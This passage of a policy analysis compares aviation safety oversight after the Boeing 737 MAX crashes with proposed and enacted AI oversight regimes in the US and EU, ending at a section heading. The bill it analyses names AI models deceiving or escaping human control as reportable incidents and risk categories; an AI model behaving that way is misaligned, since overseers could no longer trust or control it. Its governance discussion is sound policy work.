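The first major review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), came from a team that included the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It calls delegation common practice around the world and concludes that even extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. The FAA wasn't sufficiently involved in this case. Its Boeing office had to make its own findings while also supervising Boeing's unit, and some of the office's engineers had little experience with key parts of the plane. The review also criticizes the FAA for letting Boeing certify many parts of a changed design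 under older rules without examining how all the changes worked together.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but still badly misunderstood MCAS. It also found that the structure of Boeing's unit didn't ensure that its members were independent enough. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule on changed designs.

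The House committee judged the FAA more harshly, blaming its weak oversight on "regulatory capture". It documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed nobody would address safety concerns. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Their leaders had already argued that the FAA followed its process but relied on assumptions it needed to reconsider (Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020)).

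Party politics can't explain the whole disagreement, because the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, also found improper influence. It concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was recertifying the MAX after both crashes. The evidence of capture is strongest for these tests and for the managers who overruled their experts. It is weaker for the original approval of MCAS, since officials who didn't know about the redesign could hardly have ignored its dangers to please Boeing.

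These findings describe several different failures, and dividing the FAA would have addressed only some of them:

| What went wrong | Main problem | Would separate roles have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's representatives kept concerns inside the company | Delegation | Only if the new certifier used its own staff and saw Boeing's records |
| FAA certification engineers didn't know about the redesign | Information | Probably not, since another handover could lose more information |
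| The FAA's Boeing office had too few specialists | Resources | No, because two bodies would have competed for the same people |
| The FAA excused Boeing from a modern system of crew alerts, partly because of its cost | Combined roles | Possibly, if the certifier couldn't waive a rule |
| The FAA kept the MAX flying after the first crash | Combined roles | Possibly, since a separate enforcer would have had no certificate to defend |

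The last row is the best evidence against the combined agency. The FAA could not ground the MAX without admitting that it might have made a terrible mistake in certifying it. Foreign authorities had less to defend because they had mostly relied on American certification. They grounded the plane before the FAA did, even though they had less information, which makes the evidence stronger.

The FAA was slow to punish Boeing for another fault. The approved design included an alert that tells pilots when the plane's two angle sensors disagree, but it didn't work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation, complained that Boeing knew this, kept building planes with the fault and hid it for more than a year. They also complained that the FAA still wouldn't use its enforcement powers.

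### The 2020 reforms and Boeing's delegated authority

In June 2020, senators from both parties introduced a bill to strengthen certification (Claims Journal, 2020), and Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must review the important assumptions behind a new critical feature before delegating findings about it. The act also gives members of a company's unit a protected line of communication with the FAA and forbids the company to interfere with their work.

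Congress kept delegation but tried to make it harder to abuse. It also required modern crew alerts on planes certified after December 2022. When two MAX models missed that deadline, Congress exempted them in exchange for other safety improvements. Legislators too can make exceptions for a powerful manufacturer, though they did so here in a public vote.

The FAA's early penalties were small. In 2021 Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of pressure on unit members, according to HSToday. A month earlier, the Justice Department, a separate enforcer, had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in that case, mostly as compensation to airlines. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 after a later agreement.

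On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that hold the panel in place. Nobody died, but the accident showed that the reforms, which mostly concerned design, had not fixed the problems in Boeing's factory. The FAA grounded similar planes within a day and capped MAX production at 38 a month. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, blamed Boeing's inadequate training and supervision of its workers and found that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed. The FAA might not have reached that second finding if it had investigated its own inspectors.

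Boeing has since recovered much of its authority. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, but it left Boeing's design unit in place. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. The 2022 renewal was also for three years, although Boeing had asked for five, according to Air Freight News. The same report cites a count of more than 1,000 workers in the program.

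On September 12, 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a unit member to approve a MAX that the member thought didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again certify some MAX and 787 planes, with Boeing and the agency issuing the certificates in alternating weeks.

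The alternating weeks worked as a rough test of Boeing's honesty. If its staff had been much more lenient, they would probably have reported fewer problems than government inspectors found in planes from the same factories. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings from the two groups over eight months, and on July 20, 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing all airworthiness certificates for both models. By then, the cap on MAX production had risen to 47 a month, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

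This is better evidence than Boeing's assurances, but it has limits. Boeing's staff knew when the comparison was happening and had strong reason to be careful while the company was trying to regain its authority. Government inspectors didn't secretly recheck the same planes, the way the Gujarat researchers rechecked pollution readings. Matching results on finished planes also don't show how Boeing's staff would judge new software.

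The FAA scrutinizes Boeing's aircraft before approving them. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the FAA approved the largest MAX in October 2026, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Boeing had hoped to deliver it in 2020.

### The case for the combined agency

Aviation's long-run safety record is the strongest argument in the FAA's favor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in more than a decade. Whatever its flaws, the certification process has helped make an inherently dangerous activity extremely safe.

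The American run ended in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington and killed 67 people. The FAA also runs air traffic control, so it supervises a service it provides. Investigators from the separate safety board soon found 85 very close encounters between helicopters and planes in data the FAA had collected since 2021.

An agency that both writes rules and certifies designs can set rules for new technology quickly, but it can still miss dangers. When a manufacturer proposes something the existing rules don't cover, the FAA can write "special conditions" for that design without waiting to revise the general rules, as it did in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787. A separate standards committee would probably have taken longer and known less about the design. But in January 2013 two of the batteries overheated within days of each other,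 and the FAA grounded the fleet. The safety board later found that Boeing and the FAA hadn't considered how badly a short circuit inside one cell could spread.

Aviation's safety record can't show that combining the roles in one authority caused its success. Aircraft makers also benefited from better engines, better pilot training and decades of accident investigation. Europe arranges the roles differently and has a comparable record.

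### Europe's division of roles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts aviation rules, but the European Commission adopts the binding ones under laws passed by the European Parliament and the member states. EASA publishes the detailed specifications for aircraft and certifies their designs. National authorities issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, supervise most airlines and impose many of the penalties. At EASA's request, the Commission can fine companies that hold EASA certificates. Separate national bodies investigate accidents.

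In this system, a manufacturer that persuaded EASA's engineers would still need the Commission to change a binding rule. However, EASA does most of the technical work on both rules and designs, so rulemaking and certification are less separate in practice than in law. Europe has also done less to reduce dependence on the industry than to divide legal power. EASA relies on manufacturers' own design organizations to check much of their work, and it charges manufacturers fees for certification.

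Before the 737 MAX crashes, EASA had accepted much of the FAA's work under an agreement meant to avoid duplication. Afterward, EASA examined the plane itself. It let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the FAA did, and allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that had distracted the crews in both crashes. It also pressed Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data. Two competent authorities can protect the public better than one if each is willing to redo the important work, but this takes time and two groups of experts.

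### Auditing states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for national aviation systems but doesn't certify airliners or punish manufacturers. Its auditors check whether each state has adequate laws, inspectors and procedures, and they can report a "Significant Safety Concern" if a state can't properly oversee its airlines or airports.

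Other countries can press a national regulator to meet international standards. The FAA itself assesses foreign regulators against ICAO standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. In 2021 it decided that Mexico fell short, and Mexican airlines couldn't add US routes for more than two years. A national regulator may find it easier to resist its own airlines' demands when leniency would shut them out of a foreign market.

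An audit of this kind can find a weak regulator, but it could easily miss a bad decision by a regulator that is otherwise strong. Before the Lion Air crash, the United States had detailed rules, experienced inspectors and an excellent safety record, so auditors checking for these things would have had little reason to ask about one piece of flight control software.

### Certifying jurisdictions for AI

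*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes adapting this system to AI. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify states, and each state's regulator would license and inspect domestic developers. The organization's auditors would check whether a state had adopted minimum standards and was able to enforce them. Two of the paper's twelve co-authors worked for Microsoft, which would have to comply with such rules.

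States that joined would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialized chips and other AI inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with violators would risk losing its own certificate. In most international agreements, governments have to act together to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the job to others.

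Another advantage of certifying states is that national regulators inspect the AI companies, so less sensitive information has to cross borders. Governments with leading developers would worry that international inspectors might steal secrets or help other countries copy dangerous models. States without enough experts could ask the international body to monitor companies for them.

The weakness is that the international body would learn about developers mostly from the regulators it was judging. A captured or badly informed regulator could give it good paperwork, just as certifiers gave their accreditors good files. The international body would need some access to original test results, and governments would probably resist this for the same reasons they preferred audits of states.

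AI also lacks much of what makes aviation audits work. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but a model can cross a border over the internet. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls will need to evolve. Even a government that bans an imported model may have trouble telling whether a foreign company used it to design a product or write a program.

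AI also lacks agreed measurements. In *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues point out that AI has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to agree on measures, and that standards tied to one kind of system may not stay useful for long. They still recommend that the United States discuss with its G7 allies an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Public lists would be easier to start than import bans, though their usefulness would depend on the quality of the standard used to judge countries.

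Aviation regulators also learn from millions of flights a year, flight recorders and investigators who can usually work out why a plane crashed. AI has no such record, and developers replace their models much faster than Boeing replaces its planes. The FAA took nearly five years to certify a new version of an aircraft it had known since 1967. If an AI regulator took as long to review a model, the developer would have replaced that model several times before the review ended.

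The most powerful AI states would be the hardest to audit honestly. The FAA can exclude a Mexican airline with little effect on most Americans. If the international body refused to certify the United States or China, the other members would have to give up some of the world's best models and many of the products built with them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries could start first, but without the leading developers' home states, it would have few frontier companies to regulate. If those states joined, the group would depend on their cooperation, so its auditors would have a strong reason to pass them.

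## How United States AI laws and proposals divide the roles

The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the FAA. In early December 2026, it had several state laws, a detailed federal bill, and a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies. Nearly all of these rely on private organizations to check developers. They differ on whether the checks are required, whether the government must approve the checker, and what happens after a bad report.

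### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires frontier developers to publish a framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties from those that break the law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires annual outside audits. Compulsory audits stop developers from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but they don't make the auditors independent. Pollution audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, yet auditors filed false reports for the plants that hired them.

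Other states have taken up independent verification organizations (IVOs), an idea that comes from proposals for "regulatory markets" in which private overseers compete. Virginia has an IVO law, and New York legislators have introduced bills on third-party verifiers.

California's version changed a lot before becoming law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early draft in which the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would have had immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified models, which would have encouraged them to look for lenient certifiers.

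A later draft would have created a public commission. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply, one covering the requirements of California law and a stricter one based on emerging best practice. It would also have written procedures for suspending auditors, so a single public body would have been responsible for both standard setting and accreditation.

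The enacted law has no such commission. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is under 1,700 words long. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it on the California State Senate website as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The law takes effect in January 2027 and will require IVOs to meet criteria such as expertise. Newsom also signed AB 1405 that day, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

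California has therefore started with accreditation and left the other roles mostly as they were. Under SB 813, IVOs assess whether AI systems comply with state law. For a frontier developer, the most relevant state law is the 2025 act, so an IVO would largely check whether the developer had published and followed a framework it wrote itself. A developer that expects a bad result can decline to be assessed.

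Miranda Bogen defends the two laws as a first step toward a system with more required audits. That is reasonable, because a state that later makes audits compulsory will need a list of acceptable auditors. But she also told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations, and the commission would have supplied one. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. McNerney answers that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act.

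### The FRONTIER Act

The most complete federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July as H.R. 9925. It remains a bill. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
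| Large | Over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also register, publish and follow a framework, and have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also hire a licensed IVO |

A developer needs an IVO only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but sold very little would therefore not need one, however dangerous its models were. The government may raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if dangerous models become cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover their developers.

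#### Who writes the requirements

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, after public comment, and would review them every year. The bill lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model from theft. Unless the regulations go further, the developer chooses its own risk thresholds.

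IVOs would apply a more ambitious test, which the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer passes if its precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

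Suppose a model is expected to produce $300 billion of benefits but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. It passes the test if the chance of disaster is below 3%. An independent verification organization (IVO) that estimates the chance at 1% would approve the developer's precautions, one that estimates it at 5% would not, and nobody can currently show which is right. Aviation regulators also accept some risk in exchange for useful flights, but they have decades of crash statistics to work with. The test also allows more danger if a model is more useful, even when the people at risk aren't the ones who benefit.

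Private certifiers would therefore share the final say over what counts as safe enough. Developers would no longer be checked only against their own promises, but certifiers would do part of the standard setter's job.

#### Compliance and adequacy

The bill separates compliance audits, which check whether a developer followed its framework, from IVO assessments, which determine whether the framework and the developer's actual precautions are good enough.

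| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who may do it | A competent third party, with no license required | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which then publishes a redacted version | The developer and the under secretary at the same time |

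Suppose a developer's framework promises stronger safeguards once a model raises beginners' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by 50 percentage points. The developer measures an increase of 40 points and releases the model without the stronger safeguards. An auditor should report that the developer complied with its framework. An independent verification organization (IVO) could conclude from the same result that a 40-point increase is already too dangerous.

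Obernolte's earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), gave both jobs to the same IVO. More firms can check compliance than can judge catastrophic risk, so splitting the jobs spares middle-sized developers from competing for the few firms that can do both. However, nobody would have to judge whether a middle-sized developer's framework was adequate. The later bill also doesn't stop one firm from doing both jobs for a very large developer, so the regulations would have to forbid it if Congress wanted two separate opinions.

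The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, also narrowed what developers must report. The June draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. The July bill covers stolen or altered models, loss of control, some kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophe. A safeguard failure that hurt no one might not count, although investigators need evidence from near misses most of all when the full disaster would be intolerable.

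#### The license and the independence test

An organization that wants to be an IVO would have to send the under secretary a plan describing the tests and methods it will use, how it will follow up on problems, how it will keep pace with the technology, and who will do the work. The under secretary could grant a license only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

This lets IVOs try different methods, which is sensible when nobody knows the best one, but it also lets developers choose their IVO. If one IVO tests for deception for three months and another for a week, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second, much as New York's motorists preferred lenient garages. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, which would be the main limit on how far IVOs could compete on leniency.

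An applicant must also show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This is stricter than independence from a particular client, because an IVO that certifies one developer may hope for work from another. The bill doesn't define independence, but it tells the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, make IVOs report their funding sources, and have them audit their own staff and leadership.

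An IVO could almost never pass the test if it were read literally, because each very large developer hires its own IVO, and an IVO's income would come mostly from the industry it has to be independent of. The regulations would need a reason for allowing those fees but not other payments. They could require IVOs to rotate, or limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one client, but the bill doesn't require either. Oddly, the bill is more specific about the simpler compliance audit, where the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other and payment may not depend on the result. The sections on IVOs contain no such rule about payment.

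As an outside check on the market, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are. The office couldn't remove a bad IVO, but its report would make it harder for the Commerce Department to ignore one.

#### Losing the license

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license after finding any of the following:

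- Its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change compromised its independence.
- Models it verified failed the risk test.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- It broke its other duties under the act.

The fourth ground has an exception. An IVO keeps its license if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure happened because the developer didn't make the fix. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the important warnings hard to find.

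Revocation would deter a careless IVO only if someone was likely to catch it. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and could ask a licensed IVO to do it. This would allow something like the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require any. The government might also hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three IVOs had one.

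A more basic weakness is that the bill sets no deadline for licensing an IVO. The licensing rules are due within 180 days, but the duty to hire an IVO begins only one year after the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client. An under secretary who lacked staff or opposed the system could prevent any assessments by never licensing an IVO, so the capture of this one office could block all the other bodies in the chain.

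#### From a report to a penalty

An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, but the report must describe any important limit on what the IVO saw. If developers cooperated, this would be closer to AAL-2 than to the AAL-1 work common now.

The government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer's lawyers couldn't hold it back. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that response is enough. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report within a week. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The public would see a redacted version of the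 regular reports.

The US attorney general and any state attorneys general who choose to take part could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer could face this penalty for failing to follow its framework, failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or misrepresenting its response.

But the bill doesn't clearly make inadequate precautions a violation. A developer could receive a bad assessment, reply on time that it disagreed, and pay no penalty. The regulations are supposed to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, although that phrase appears in the provisions about licensing IVOs. As written, the bill enforces the developer's own promises more firmly than the IVO's judgment. That gives developers another reason to promise little, even though a weak framework would look bad in the published assessment.

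Two enforcers are better than one if either can act alone, and the bill would partly achieve this by letting both the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue developers. However, a state attorney general couldn't sue a developer while the US attorney general was suing it over the same violation, and a federal case would put an earlier state case on hold. The state case could resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision. A federal official who wanted to protect a developer might therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

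#### Immunity for IVOs

The bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, provided they held a license at the time. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct, which the victim has to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill doesn't protect the model's developer from these lawsuits.

The definition of willful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It covers someone who intentionally pursues a wrongful purpose, knows there is no justification, and disregards a risk so great that harm is highly probable. An IVO that skipped an important test out of laziness would fall far short of this definition. If the model helped criminals do $5 billion of damage to banks without injuring anybody, the banks couldn't sue the IVO even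 if it had lied on purpose.

Few organizations would assess a frontier developer without some protection from lawsuits, but the bill's protection covers much more than honest mistakes. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting important facts but sets no fine for doing so. An IVO that did so would mainly risk losing its license and facing any penalties that other laws impose for lying to the government.

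#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary has the strongest power and could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the secretary can issue it without warning if there is no time to give one. It also covers modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. A person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years, and civil penalties can reach $10 million a day.

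A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the commerce secretary or someone the secretary designates conducts it. No court can review the order during that time unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it based on new findings. A federal court in Washington can review a final order.

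The secretary wouldn't need a judge's permission to act while a dangerous model was spreading, which is right for emergencies. But a secretary who wanted to punish a company could delay its most important release for six weeks and let the order lapse before any judge had looked at the evidence. The secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days, while they stay in force, would protect companies better without adding much danger.

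The bill also makes this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials couldn't legally use another power to avoid the written findings and notices to Congress. But if the commerce secretary refused to act, no other federal official could step in on those grounds.

The Commerce Department would therefore write the rules, license the certifiers and issue emergency orders. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary and could influence all three jobs. The remaining separation comes from private IVOs, the Justice Department, the states and the courts.

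#### State laws under the bill

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Illinois's compulsory audits are an obvious candidate for preemption. The bill says states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that existing obligations would not survive, though the word "new" leaves some room to argue that they would. California's two 2026 laws look less likely to be preempted, since SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 mainly concerns auditors.

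A single national rule would save developers from preparing several versions of the same audit, but it would also prevent states from passing their own laws as a backup if the federal government wrote weak rules or licensed no IVOs. The limit on state laws has no delayed starting date, while the federal audits would begin a year or more after the act became law, so there might be a period with neither state laws nor federal audits.

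### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, 2026, the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment.
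2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the response.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They would therefore write the requirements, choose the outside checkers and decide what to do about the results.

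Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described it as "nonbinding". The accord creates no new legal duties, though it says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

#### The December deadlines

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up on the accord. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

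On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
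| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check the company's progress |

The auditors will be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. A company might benefit from asking its auditor early whether its standards are specific enough to audit. But an auditor that helps write the standards would later be assessing its own advice, the conflict that Desai warned about. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

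No rule sets out who qualifies, so the auditor could be a team of experienced model evaluators or a consultancy that has never tested a frontier model. Private standard setters may fill part of this gap. Desai points to a new joint offering from an accountants' association and AIUC, which runs a certification for AI agents. The offering combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests, but companies could ignore it.

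Under the accord, an auditor's unfavorable report would go to the board committee, and no one would be required to send it further. The reporting procedure for financial auditors is similar but has a final step, in which the auditor goes to the SEC.

#### Promises without penalties

The accord's defenders can point out that six major developers have promised to hire auditors within weeks, while Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act. Auditors could also learn what access they need and which controls they can test before anyone writes those details into law. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The vice president also said he would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order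 and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Basu describes the agreement as formal self-regulation in response to an alarming series of safety failures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start". Microsoft and Amazon, among others, didn't sign, and a signatory could leave as soon as an audit became inconvenient. If one company hired a demanding auditor and its rivals didn't, that company would be the one with embarrassing findings to deal with.

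The accord may be partly enforceable. If a company only pretended to hire an independent auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might treat its promise as deception. But the commission would have trouble proving that a company had failed to "aim" to hold a meeting, or that an auditor wasn't "independent", since the accord doesn't define that term.

The commission's double role is another problem. Its chairman helps lead the task force that negotiates with these companies, while the commission investigates two of them. A company might agree to a task force request in the hope of gentler treatment in the investigation, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. The FRONTIER Act is also open to political pressure, but it would require written reasons and notice to Congress before the government stopped a model.

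The following table shows how the roles fall under California's new laws, the federal bill and the accord:

| Measure | Who writes the requirements | Who checks | Who approves and hires the checker | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | The legislature, through existing state law; developers write their own frameworks | An IVO or other auditor, if the developer wants one | The state sets requirements for IVOs and registers auditors; the developer hires one | The attorney general enforces the 2025 framework law; SB 813 assessments are voluntary |
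| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | The under secretary sets minimum rules; the developer writes the framework | An outside auditor | Nobody approves the auditor in advance; the developer hires and pays it | The US attorney general and participating states |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Congress sets the general test; each IVO proposes methods for the under secretary to approve | A licensed IVO | The under secretary licenses it; the developer hires it | The US attorney general and participating states for breaches of duty; the commerce secretary for imminent catastrophic risks |
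| White House accord (voluntary) | The companies | An internal team and an outside auditor | Nobody approves the auditor; the company hires it | Nobody, apart from general law on deception |

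## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China divide the roles

The White House accord depends on companies keeping their promises, whereas the European Union's AI Act is binding law. The act divides oversight of high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, among national authorities and private certifiers across 27 countries. It gives most of the oversight of general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to the European Commission's AI Office.

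### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's system for high-risk AI copies its product law. In each member state, a notifying authority decides which certifiers may become notified bodies and supervises them. It can leave the assessment of certifiers to the national accreditor. Notified bodies examine AI systems and issue certificates that last at most four or five years before renewal. Market surveillance authorities enforce the rules once a system is on sale. They can demand documents and order a company to fix or withdraw a system, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

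A notified body that refuses a certificate has to tell the authority that designated it and the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a rejected company to quietly try elsewhere. But most of the uses the act lists as high-risk don't need an outside certifier at all:

| Type of system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonized standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
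| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

Biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities are an odd exception. If one needs an outside check, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so it might later have to take action against a system it had approved itself, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

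Self-assessment leaves hard judgments to the provider. For example, the act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to allow human oversight. Just Security asks what a provider should do if people can't effectively oversee its most accurate system.

Providers also have some influence over whether the rules apply to them. AI used as a safety component of a regulated product can count as high-risk. Under the 2026 amendments, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A manufacturer could therefore be tempted to describe safety software as a convenience feature, although an authority could challenge that description.

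#### Late rules, authorities and certifiers

The postponed rules apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so companies have a reason to launch early. New bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

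Late standards caused only part of the delay. According to the Official Journal, member states also contributed by setting up their authorities and certification arrangements late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. The few draft plans in circulation centralized the supervision of certifiers but split market surveillance among several bodies.

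The certifiers will be designated even later. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation under the AI Act to begin in early 2027 at the earliest, because it depends on further EU and national rules. On that timetable, no medical-device certifiers had been designated under the act by December 2026. Manufacturers already faced long waits when the EU tightened its rules after the PIP scandal, and they could face another queue before August 2028.

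Dividing enforcement among countries gives some protection against regulatory capture. If one authority shielded a local company, another could still act against the same product in its own market. Certification is less protected, because a provider can pick a notified body anywhere in the EU, as PIP did when it hired a German one. All 27 governments must also find AI experts, and the missed deadlines suggest that many have struggled with the simpler task of completing the paperwork.

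### The code of practice for general-purpose models

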